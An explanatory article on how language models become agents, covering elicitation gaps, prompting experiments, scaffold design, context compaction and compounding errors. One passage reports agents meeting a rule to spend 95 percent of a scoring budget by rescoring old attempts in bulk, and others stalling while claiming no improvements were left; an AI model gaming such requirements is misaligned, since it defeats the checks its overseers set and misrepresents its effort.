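# Turning a language model into an agent: how much work it takes and what that means for safety

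## What separates a language model from an agent

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. An agent is a model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the result until the task is done. The same network can serve as both. Turning a language model into an agent takes some mixture of written instructions, a program around the model and further training. How much work this takes matters to anyone who has to judge, before a model's release, what people will be able to do with it.

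### Base model, chat model, agent

Training a language model starts with pretraining. The network receives the opening of a document, such as a news story, a file of code or a forum thread, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it predicts what comes next slightly better. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call a network that has only been pretrained a base model. They point out that predicting text well takes a lot of ability. A model needs some grasp of long multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, and it needs the rules of chess to continue the records of many different chess games.

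The unit of prediction is the token, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of the model as a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. A separate procedure converts the scores into probabilities, typically with the softmax formula

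$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature piles the probability onto the best-scoring tokens and a high one spreads it out. The procedure then picks a token, adds it to the list and calls the function again, so a paragraph of output takes a hundred or more rounds. The list has a maximum length, the context window, and text outside the window has no influence on the next token. The prompt is whatever text somebody puts in the window to begin with.

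A base model predicts how a text will continue, and nothing in that process specifies a task. Suppose a user working on the code for a small web shop types, "One of my tests fails. It expects a total of 90 and gets 100. Please fix it." The model might continue this as a forum post, adding the poster's Python version and "thanks in advance", then a reply from a second user asking to see the code and a complaint from a third that the question comes up every week. This is quite a good prediction, because web pages that open that way often continue that way.

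Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. To make a chat model, developers lay out text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and adjust the parameters until the assistant's turns are helpful and accurate. The model still predicts tokens, but the most likely continuation of a question is now an answer. Even a base model will do this to some extent if the prompt looks like a dialogue, and Marks and colleagues mention an early set-up that placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Given the failing test, a chat model says that the code probably never subtracts the discount, suggests looking at the function that computes the total, and shows what a corrected line could look like. This advice may be right, but the test still fails because nobody has changed the code.

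An agent runs the test, reads the error message, opens the file, changes the line that leaves out the discount and runs the test again. The model still only produces text. It writes a command, and an ordinary program runs it and puts the output in the context window, where it affects the next prediction. That program is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness.

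A language model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal by taking in observations, keeping track of the state of the task, deciding, acting and adapting to feedback. This definition excludes a single call to a model, however clever the reply. It also excludes a fixed script, such as one that reruns the same tests every night regardless of earlier results.

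### Competence and performance

The base model that produced forum chatter may still have been capable of finding the missing discount. Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they actually do on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in the 1960s. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) restate it for machines without referring to what a machine "knows". They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

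Performance doesn't always reflect competence. A student can do well by cheating, or know the material but panic and fail the exam. Another might fail a problem in mental arithmetic but solve it immediately with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models almost always apply the distinction in one direction, doubting that successes show competence but accepting failures as evidence that it is missing.

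Researchers can measure how much a failed test understates a model's ability. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested the same ability in two ways. One of their passages describes a pleasant breakfast outdoors and ends "It almost made up for the lack of", where the missing word is "coffee". In the direct test, they gave the model the passage and read off the probability it assigned to "coffee". In the indirect test, they first asked which word was most likely to come next in the text, then read off the probability of the same word, so the model also had to understand the question. Hu and Frank call this extra burden a task demand, a term from child psychology, where a toddler may fail a test only because they didn't understand the instructions. Across word prediction, grammar and two kinds of reasoning problem, models scored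 lower on the more demanding version, and the drop was largest in models with fewer parameters or less training.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggested treating the probabilities a language model assigns to strings of text as a measure of its competence, and its answers to prompts as a measure of its performance. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared the two measures across many languages. In the languages with the most training text, the gap for base models from Google's Gemma 3 family was about 47 percentage points at one billion parameters and 7 points at 27 billion. The gap persisted in models that had gone through post-training.

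Those figures show the problem shrinking as models grow, but they come from short questions about language, where the only extra demand is to understand what the question asks. Repairing a program requires other skills too, such as writing commands in the exact format that the scaffold accepts, and even a large model can fail at these. Measuring probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because there is no single string whose probability represents the ability to fix a project.

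Sometimes the only obstacle is the amount of computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it answers. The test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few passes the model favoured "jars", but after more passes it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The parameters and the sentence stayed the same throughout, so anyone who had stopped the experiment early would have wrongly concluded that the model was unable to answer correctly.

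An ability of this kind is called latent, meaning that a model can show it with the right prompt, scaffold or light training but does not do so by default. Elicitation means getting a model to show its latent abilities. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual methods, including better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, an agent scaffold, and generating several answers and keeping the best. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it would achieve with better elicitation.

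### How much help counts

That last definition doesn't settle whether a model that relies on a tool has done the task itself, and a dispute over analogies turns on this question. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so MNO becomes what?". Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw the scores fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count letter positions, which the models do badly unless they can run code. Millière and Rathkopf, who recount the exchange, lean towards the reply. Both sides could accept all the results and still disagree about whether a model that needs a code interpreter to count has solved the puzzle itself.

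A model should be credited with an ability only if it succeeds reliably. Harding and Sharadin show why success under some conditions is not enough. They imagine a program that ignores its input and draws every token at random. Left running long enough, it will write the correct repair for the shop's discount, but nobody would conclude that it can program. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a way to measure reliability. If a model's true success rate on a problem is $p$, the chance that it fails 128 times in a row is $(1-p)^{128}$, which drops to 5 percent when $p$ is about 3/128, or 0.023. A model with no success in 128 attempts therefore very probably succeeds less than 2.3 percent of the time, and the paper treats such a problem as out of reach. It counts a problem as feasible only when the success rate clears a second, higher threshold, so that a limited number of attempts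 will reliably solve it.

The right threshold for a success rate depends on the use. A rate of one in a hundred is useless in a tutor but may be enough for a programmer whose test suite automatically identifies the one good repair. For some harmful outputs, even one success is too many.

Reliability does not settle the matter either, because a prompt can contain the answer. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a user who tells a chat model to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is right every time, but it is no evidence that the model can add. They suggest varying the input. A model that is adding will change its answer if 23 becomes 24, and should give the same answer if the question is reworded with the same numbers. Similarly, planting a different bug in the web shop will show whether the model succeeded only because the prompt contained the corrected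 line or because it had memorised the repaired project from its pretraining text.

Scaffolds and training raise the same difficulty in a less obvious form. A scaffold could contain so much hand-written logic for repairing web shops that the model hardly matters. Harding and Sharadin think a very elaborate scaffold is best regarded as part of a new model, so the ability belongs to the combination. They also think that fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of task) strictly speaking produces a different model. But if fine-tuning can bring out an ability with very little computing power compared with the original training, they accept this as indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. They suggest that the computing power needed could measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

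All of this amounts to putting a budget on the help. Let $S(h)$ be the share of tasks that a model completes with help $h$, let $h_0$ be the help it had when somebody tested it, and let $B$ be all the help that fits the budget. The elicitation gap is then

$$\max_{h \in B} S(h) - S(h_0)$$

Without the limit $B$, the first term is 100 percent for every model, because the help could include the answers. With a limit, the gap depends on whose budget $B$ represents. The AI Security Institute bases its experiments on the people who might misuse a model, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can pay for. The same model can have a wide elicitation gap for a well-funded laboratory and almost none for a novice who has only a chat window.

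Published results often omit even $h_0$. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) surveyed 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and argues that a claim about a model's capabilities applies only to the configuration tested unless it comes with an account of how the testers elicited them. Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. Of the full-text articles on such models, 21.2 percent stated which setting the researchers used.

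The work of turning a base model into an agent that gets the test to pass can be measured in lines of scaffold code, hours or months of engineers' time, the number of example solutions or human ratings used in further training, or compute, meaning the processing used in training and in each run. These measures do not convert neatly into one another. For example, a hundred-line scaffold may take an afternoon to write, or it may take half a year of failed designs to reach.

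Safety depends a good deal on how much work it takes to turn a language model into an agent. If one engineer can do it in a few days, testing the plain chat model reveals little about what strangers will have built on it a month later, and a company that releases a model's parameters to the public has in effect released the agent too. If it takes a training run that only a few companies can afford, most outsiders will get roughly the abilities that the developer measured, and only those companies can choose to build the agent. In both cases, someone still has to test whether the refusals a model learned in conversation hold up when its output is a command that a program will execute.

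## What prompting alone can bring out

A prompt leaves a model's parameters as they are and changes only the text that the model continues. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an output of $n$ tokens and $\theta$ the parameters, the probability of the output is

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Prompting changes $x$ and leaves $\theta$ as it is. The base model that continued a message about a failing test as a forum thread would probably continue it with a corrected line of code if the message came at the end of a maintenance log where every earlier bug report is followed by one. The first few tokens of the output matter most because they influence all the tokens that follow.

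Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how far a tuned chat model departs from its base model. They had the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests. For each token it picked, they checked how highly the base version ranked that token given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the "cannot" that opens a refusal, and they clustered near the start of the answers. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model wrote a fluent answer.

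These percentages make the base model look somewhat closer to the chat model than it is, because every comparison starts from text that the chat model wrote. In three pairs of models, 5 to 7 percent of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. At that rate, a 200-token answer would have ten or more places where the base model would probably have chosen a different token, and one early difference can be enough for it to write a forum thread instead of an answer.

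### Instructions and worked examples

A base model follows an instruction only if documents that contain such an instruction tend to go on to fulfil it, and many don't. Lin and colleagues found that base models often respond to a bare question by repeating it, adding more questions or supplying background. A template with separate headings for the question and the answer helps, since it marks where the answer should start and stop. With the template alone, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 2.90 out of 5 across six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, when OpenAI's models judged its answers to the study's 1,000 requests.

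The paper's own method, URIAL, puts three worked examples and a general description of a good assistant above the user's question, 1,011 tokens in all. The example answers are written like a chat assistant's, with a friendly response to the question, numbered points and a closing summary. With this prompt, the same model scored 4.33, against 4.47 for the chat version that Meta had tuned with human feedback. With plain, terse example answers, it scored only 3.18. On two stronger base models, Mistral-7B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, URIAL slightly beat the official tuned versions. Three fixed examples can't contain the facts needed for a thousand different requests, so the knowledge in the answers had to come from pretraining.

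A year later the result looked weaker. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared base models using URIAL with their tuned versions on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores an answer out of 10 and then scores the answer to a follow-up question. Across nine pairs of models, the tuned version scored higher seven times on the first turn and all nine times on the second. The base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI gave the researchers access to, scored 7.96 on first turns and 5.04 on second turns with URIAL, while the tuned GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03.

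Some of URIAL's performance also came from the decoding settings rather than the prompt. One version of Mistral-7B scored 6.52 on first turns with no examples when the temperature was zero and repetition was penalized. Adding the three examples raised the score only to 6.99, and the written rules for a good assistant made hardly any difference. When Zhao and colleagues matched each example answer with the wrong question, the score fell to 5.04. Adding more good examples stopped helping somewhere between ten and thirty examples.

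The second turn matters because an agent does nearly all its work after the first, responding to the results of earlier actions. URIAL's examples all end after one answer, which makes another self-contained answer the likely continuation, and adding more such examples lowered second-turn scores further. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two turns, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73. Mistral-7B's score barely changed. The prompt was therefore part of the problem for at least one of the two models, but answering a follow-up question is much easier than completing a repair that takes thirty steps.

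### Requests to reason first

When a prompt asks a model to reason before answering, the model's intermediate steps become part of its context. A model asked for just the answer to 347 × 28 has to find it with only the computation used to generate a few tokens. If the prompt makes a worked solution likely, the model first writes 347 × 20 = 6,940 and 347 × 8 = 2,776, and then only has to add two numbers already in its context.

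In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested requests to reason on models of up to a trillion parameters. They measured pass@20, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds. On school word problems, the base version of Kimi-K2, a very large Chinese model, scored 98.9 percent with only the request to reason, and adding worked examples didn't improve this. On medical calculations, examples raised its score from 76.2 to 89.4 percent but lowered that of a three-billion-parameter Llama from 62.1 to 46.4 percent. All these conditions included the request to reason, so the experiment can't show how much the request itself added.

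Munjal and colleagues also found that tuned models scored well below their base versions on the word problems when the prompt held no examples. The gap was 32.7 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. This result is hard to interpret because the base models used a sampling method that forces each attempt to begin with a different token, while the tuned models used ordinary repeated sampling. The base models may therefore have had more varied attempts. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) found the reverse on the narrow task of spotting illicit promotion in text. With 32 worked examples in the prompt, tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen all beat their base versions.

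### Recent base models

Worked examples still help small base models, but most of the gap to tuned versions remains. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested four base models of up to four billion parameters on mathematics, science, coding, writing, health advice and function calling. Their weighted average score was 7.5 with the standard prompt and 18.1 with worked examples, compared with 51.1 for the developers' tuned versions. The prompt with worked examples also left out the chat markup that the standard prompt put around each question. That markup means little to a base model, so some of the gain may come from removing it.

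Function calling is the part closest to an agent's work, because the model has to write a call to a program with exactly the right arguments. The examples raised the score only from 1.5 to 1.7, while the tuned versions scored 85.0.

A base model's size doesn't ensure that prompting alone will make it a capable agent. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects, with solutions that automatic tests can check. Each model was given a scaffold and the bare description of each task. Five of the six solved nothing, including the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose tuned version solves 80.6 percent. The sixth, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, solved 20.2 percent.

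A better prompt can considerably raise base models' scores. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave base models a document to continue rather than treating them as defective chat models. The document was written as a trajectory, the full record of an attempt at a task, with the reasoning in ordinary prose and tags around each command and its result. The first three steps came from a tuned model's attempt at the same problem, and the base model continued from there. Six base models solved between 7 and 38 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in one attempt, with no change to their parameters. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5 solved 24 percent without the three opening steps, roughly in line with Yu and colleagues' figure, and 33 percent with them. Qin and colleagues didn't test any of the five models that had scored zero, so we don't know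 how many tasks those would solve with such an opening.

The three steps give the model some real help, since they may show the project's layout or open a relevant file. It's also unclear how "untuned" a recent base model is. Qin and colleagues tracked one of their own models through pretraining, and its success rate rose from 10 to 27 percent during the stage that first included text resembling agent trajectories, although that stage also introduced longer documents. Yu and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.5 did better than the others because it was already familiar with such text. Default behaviour also varies between base models. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reports that untuned Qwen3 models wrote orderly numbered plans, while untuned Llama 3 models looped or echoed the prompt. A prompt can draw out agent-like text only if the model learned to produce it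 in pretraining, and developers now seem to include more of it in the pretraining data.

### Models already tuned as agents

A model trained as an agent will run commands and read the results without any examples. A prompt mostly changes how long the model works and how it spends its effort.

Experiments from June 2026 measured how much prompting alone could improve an agent's results on optimization tasks. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions for a smaller model that composed poems, so that the poems would please a hidden judge. The agent could ask the judge to score poems, up to a fixed budget of scores. With a bigger budget, it used more scores but a smaller share of the budget. The experimenters then told the agent, in a short note, that near-perfect results were possible and that a middling score was far from the best, and gave general advice on trying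 different hypotheses. Results improved, although the agent asked for no more scores than before. With the largest budget, 10,000 scores, it asked for fewer but wrote about 1.3 times as many tokens. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, just stating that good results were possible raised performance from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalized scale.

Simply pressuring the agent worked badly. In one version, a program intercepted every final submission and told the agent to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs, the model eventually wrote that it had no improvements left, then kept replying without spending more of the budget on scoring, leaving more than half of it unspent on average. When agents had to spend 95 percent of the budget before submitting, they used it up by rescoring old attempts in large batches. A long instruction to really try didn't help either. The best results, about double the original at every budget,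 came from combining the note with regular handovers to a fresh copy of the agent, which is more a matter of managing context than of wording.

The note did include the fact that a near-perfect solution to the task existed, though. The experimenters knew this, but someone who sets an agent to work on an open problem usually doesn't.

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, removed that complication by changing one instruction that carried no information about the task. Both versions of the agent ran on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the same tools. The first was told, "Continue working until you have completed your task." The second was told to work for as long as it could proceed confidently, and to stop and report whenever it was unsure. Nobody read the reports, and a script answered each one by reminding the agent of the goal and telling it to carry on.

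Rodionov ran both versions on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks. The effort settings in the table control how much the model reasons.

| Model and effort setting | ARC-AGI-3, "continue" | ARC-AGI-3, "stop and report" | Terminal-Bench, "continue" | Terminal-Bench, "stop and report" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 79.4 | 80.3 |
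| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 82.8 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.3 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 86.9 | 85.4 |

The agent that stopped to report also did better in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, by up to 5.2 points. Each figure averages only two or three runs of a whole test set, so the small Terminal-Bench differences could easily be noise. The gains on the ARC-AGI-3 games also came with costs that were 2 to 52 percent higher. Rodionov didn't compare the versions at equal cost, and the instruction may have worked simply by making the agent think more. Turning up the effort setting did more than rewording the prompt, adding 23 points for GPT-5.5.

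An agent built specially for ARC-AGI-3 still beat both general versions, scoring 53.2 with GPT-5.5 on high effort and 97.9 with GPT-5.6-sol on maximum. It had no extra rules or solutions, but its program organized the records of play and controlled when to restart. The general agent's prompt already included the advice to restart a game after losing and otherwise avoid restarting, but the model applied this rule less well than a short script did. When Rodionov moved the decision from the model to the script, the gap between the general and specialized agents shrank by 34 to 60 percent.

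### Where prompts stop working

A prompt can help a model use knowledge already in its parameters, or it can supply new knowledge. Suppose the web shop calculates discounts with an in-house library that wasn't in the model's training data. Asking the model to reason carefully won't tell it the names of the library's functions, and it may well invent plausible ones. Someone has to paste in the documentation or give the model a way to open it. A prompt that supplies enough information eventually gives away the answer. Qin and colleagues stopped at three opening steps because longer openings began to include parts of the correct repair.

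More experience in the context doesn't reliably help either. Rodionov let agents solve seven practice mazes, with the map visible, before the scored one. With GPT-5.5 on high effort, the "continue" agent's score fell from 50.9 to 46.7. The newer GPT-5.6-sol, on extra-high effort, gained about two points from the same practice.

Reliability over many steps is a bigger obstacle for base models. MiMo-V2.5, the strongest of the six on SWE-bench with the scaffold that Qin and colleagues used for most of their analysis, solved 59.4 percent of the 500 tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 16.4 percent in all eight. After a failed test it made a valid new edit 28 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for its tuned version, and about a third of its attempts ended with no repair. Invalid commands explain only part of this. Qin and colleagues' own model, just before trajectory-like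 text entered its pretraining, wrote valid commands 97 percent of the time but solved 10 percent of the tasks. At that rate, the chance of writing thirty valid commands in a row is about 40 percent, if errors are independent.

The layout of a prompt also affects how well a model performs. Qin and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 the same 100 software-repair tasks in four formats. It solved 4 percent with every step in JSON, a strict notation that programs use to exchange data, 22 percent with lightly marked-up prose, 27 percent with tags alone, and 33 percent with prose and tags together. Replacing the opening steps with ones from another model's attempts changed the results by no more than 3 points, so the layout mattered far more than the particular example. A tester who tried only JSON would have concluded that the model almost never repairs software.

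## How a scaffold lets a model act

A scaffold runs the commands that a model writes and gives it the results. The model keeps nothing between calls, so every new prompt has to contain whatever it needs to choose the next action. In outline, the program looks like this:

```
history = [system_prompt, tool_descriptions, task]
for step in range(max_steps):
    if length(history) > threshold:
        history = [system_prompt, tool_descriptions, task, summarize(history)]
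    reply = model(history)
    action = parse(reply)
    if action == SUBMIT:
        return "submitted"
    result = run(action)
    history = history + [reply, result]
return "out of steps"
```

In the web shop example, a test fails because the total is 100 instead of 90. The history starts with standing instructions, a description of one tool (a command line) and the user's request. On the first pass through the loop, the model writes that it should reproduce the failure, then writes a command to run the test. The scaffold runs the command and appends the output, which includes the name of the function that returned 100. On the second pass, the model writes a command to print this function. The printout shows that the function adds up the prices and looks up the discount but doesn't subtract it from the sum it returns.

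On the third pass, the model writes a command that corrects the last line of the function. This command prints nothing when it works, so the scaffold appends an exit code of 0 to show that it ran. On the fourth pass, the model reruns the test, which now succeeds. It then writes the agreed word for submitting, and the loop ends. The program contains no instruction to open a function named in an error message. The model chose that step because the error message was in its context when it wrote the next command.

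### The parts of the loop

The system prompt is the standing text at the top of the history. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, most of them built for programming, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The prompt in mini-SWE-agent, a research scaffold, tells the model little more than that it is a helpful assistant with access to a computer. Longer prompts limit the length of replies, and six of the eleven warn the model against making changes that nobody asked for. None of the eleven prompts specifies which harmful requests to refuse, so refusals depend on the model's training and the provider's own controls.

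A rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it. In OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, the editing tool's description includes a warning that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that checks whether it has.

A scaffold gives the model a description of each tool it can use, with the tool's name, an explanation in words and the parameters it takes. Claude Code defines 43 tools, while mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line and relies on what the model learned in pretraining about ordinary programs. Long lists use many tokens because the scaffold sends them again each time it calls the model. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, connected five scaffolds to a server that offers 44 tools for working with GitHub, a site that hosts software projects.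 Four scaffolds sent all 44 descriptions every time. The fifth, Hermes, sent seven and let the model look up the others. Its median successful run used 71,000 input tokens, compared with 217,000 for the other four. Hermes also differs from them in other ways, so the shorter list may not explain the whole difference.

The scaffold also resends the history. If the fixed text takes $f$ tokens and each step adds $a$, then $n$ steps send

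$$nf + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With $f = 2{,}000$ and $a = 1{,}000$, twenty steps send 230,000 tokens, although the history never grows beyond 22,000. Providers soften this by charging less for text they have recently processed. Alier Forment and colleagues used an agent to build and analyse their own study, and its input outnumbered its output 437 to 1, with 97 percent of the input coming from such a cache.

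Parsing turns the model's reply into something a program can run. When a reply hits its length limit, the command inside it may be cut short and still look valid, so Pi, a deliberately small agent, does not run any command from a truncated reply. File edits can also go wrong, because the model has to quote the text it is replacing and may get a space wrong. Claude Code accepts only an exact match, while Gemini CLI tries progressively looser matches and then uses a model to repair the edit if those fail. Codex uses operating system features to isolate the commands it runs from the rest of the computer, while several of the other agents run commands directly on the user's machine by default.

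Most of the eleven scaffolds stop when the model replies without calling a tool. Because this leaves the stopping point up to the model, developers add their own limits. Gemini CLI allows 100 turns by default and aborts after five identical tool calls. OpenCode asks the user what to do after three identical calls, while Pi deliberately has no limit.

### Shortening the history

A long task eventually fills the context window. Like the pseudocode, seven of the eleven agents handle this with compaction, in which a model summarizes the history once it passes a threshold. Gemini CLI compacts the history when it fills half the window, and keeps the latest 30 percent word for word. Claude Code does so when the window is nearly full, then restores up to five files after the summary.

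A summary loses information, but this seems to hurt strong models' performance little. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, with summarization thresholds between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens. Scores ranged from 3.7 percentage points lower to 5.6 points higher than with the full history. For each model, scores fell by more than two points in at most 5 of 22 settings, and the estimated cost fell by at least half.

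Some of those settings were a weak test. On SWE-bench Verified, the full history of a GPT-5.6 Sol run peaked at a median of 18,000 tokens, so a threshold of 36,000 would not have affected most runs. Belcak and colleagues also tested a much harsher setting, in which the model rewrote its summary after every action and the scaffold discarded everything else. Opus 4.5 solved 70.2 percent of the SWE-bench tasks this way, compared with 70.0 percent with the full history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 84.4 to 82.4 percent on SWE-bench and from 87.6 to 84.3 percent on Terminal-Bench.

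It's easy to construct a task where compaction loses information the agent needs. Belcak and colleagues imagine an agent that tosses a coin many times and must later report the result of one particular toss. A short summary can't hold every result. Their remedy is to save the full record in a file the agent can search, which works as long as the agent realizes it needs to look.

### Scaffolds and fixed pipelines

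A program can call a model several times and give it tools without making it an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes a test for the difference. A system qualifies if it does four things while the task is running. It runs a loop in which the model's next action depends on the result of the last one, and it gives the model tools that can change something outside the model. It also selects what enters and leaves the context, and it has at least one control, such as a spending cap or an automatic test, that works regardless of what the model outputs.

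A pipeline that always retrieves documents, drafts an answer and formats it doesn't meet the requirement for a loop, because no result can change the order of the steps. It doesn't meet the requirement for context either, because earlier results don't affect what it retrieves. In the web shop example, a pipeline might find the most relevant file, ask for a corrected version and run the test. If the discount were in a different file, the pipeline would report a failure, whereas an agent could search for that file.

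The condition on context is harder to apply. De Macedo requires a scaffold to select context based on the content of the task, and says that cutting the history when it gets too long isn't enough. Read strictly, this excludes mini-SWE-agent, which never removes anything from its history, although Barbaste and colleagues treat it as a complete scaffold. Researchers have used mini-SWE-agent to solve most of SWE-bench Verified, so selecting context looks more like a feature of good design than a requirement for acting, which leaves the loop and the tools as the main parts of the definition.

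Pipelines can be competitive with agent loops, as Barbaste and colleagues note of Agentless on an easier version of SWE-bench. Agentless locates a bug, repairs it and checks the repair, always in that order. A fixed sequence suits a model that makes poor decisions about what to do next, because it leaves fewer decisions to the model.

### How small a scaffold can be

The core of the mini-SWE-agent scaffold is about 100 lines of Python, inside a project of roughly 5,000. Codex has about 1.1 million lines. Barbaste and colleagues report that mini-SWE-agent's published scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of far larger systems, although the scores come from different models and different times. Most of the extra code in larger systems handles things such as permissions, crash recovery and user interfaces. About three-fifths of OpenCode's code, excluding tests, is in the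 programs through which people use it.

Barbaste and colleagues end with their own scaffold, a sketch of about 90 lines that follows ten of their eighteen design recommendations. They ran no benchmarks, so one can only guess how well it would perform.

There is better evidence that removing parts does little harm. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks such as engineering simulations and financial analysis. They also wrote a simplified version of the OpenClaw scaffold, without its long-term memory and user preferences. With GPT-5.5, the simplified version passed 23.0 percent of the tasks, against 21.1 percent for the original. Alier Forment and colleagues tested seven scaffolds on a short job in an online code repository. The two smallest, Pi and Tau, completed all eight of their runs in the main experiment, and a median successful run used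 about a twentieth of the tokens needed by the scaffold that used the most.

One engineer can therefore write a working loop in a day or so if the model is already good at choosing commands. A company that wants to sell an agent to the public has far more to build, but little of it affects whether the agent can do the task.

### Variations on the loop

All eleven agents use some form of ReAct, a pattern that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, takes an action, receives the result and repeats, as in the web-shop repair. Acting lets the model look up facts it would otherwise have to guess, and the written reasoning leaves a record of what it was trying to do. The reasoning also adds text at every step, which stays in the history.

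An agent may also start editing before it understands the problem, or focus on one detail and neglect half of the request. Some scaffolds therefore separate planning from execution. In planning mode, the coding agent of the French company Mistral lets the model edit only the plan file until the plan has passed a review. This adds a round of work to every task, which would be a waste of time for a small fix such as a missing discount. A plan written too early can also be wrong about code that the model hasn't yet read.

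A model samples its next action, and a single sample may be a poor one. A scaffold can have the model generate several proposals and a rater, often the same model with a different prompt, choose among them. If each proposal has a 60 percent chance of being good, independently of the others, at least one of three will be good 94 percent of the time, but the agent gets the full benefit only if the rater always picks a good one when there is one. Generating three proposals also takes about three times as much compute as generating one, before any rating. SWE-Search goes further and explores a branching tree of attempts, which requires returning to earlier states. An agent can do this easily when it is working on a copy of a code project, but it can't undo an email it has already sent.

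Searching a large project can fill the context with irrelevant files. The model can instead give the search to a subagent, which works in a separate context and returns only a short report. Several subagents can also work at the same time. Barbaste and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of its research system, in which a lead agent with parallel subagents beat a single agent by 90.2 percent on internal tests. The multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic didn't compare it with a single agent that had the same token budget, so some of the gain may come from doing more work. Subagents can miss things because they receive only the information the lead agent passes on.

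External memory stores information that has to outlast the context window. Codex has the model maintain notes that carry over between sessions, and Gemini CLI has it write lasting facts to an ordinary text file. Reading and writing these notes takes extra steps, and a wrong note can mislead every later session. For example, if the agent recorded that the shop's discounts were fixed sums and the owner later switched to percentages, the agent would begin its next repair with a false assumption.

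### Where loops fail

Small error rates compound over a long task. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and one uncorrected error ruins the task, the chance of finishing $n$ steps is $p^n$. At $p = 0.95$, an agent completes a four-step repair 81 percent of the time but a fifty-step task only 8 percent of the time. To finish half of its fifty-step tasks, it would need a success rate of about 98.6 percent per step.

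The calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that can see its mistakes. If the agent catches and repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors, the chance of success becomes

$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

With $r = 0.8$, the 8 percent rises to about 61 percent, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take. Test results and error messages therefore matter a great deal, and an agent does worse on work where nothing reveals an error until the end. Real errors aren't independent, because one wrong belief about the project can spoil ten steps in a row.

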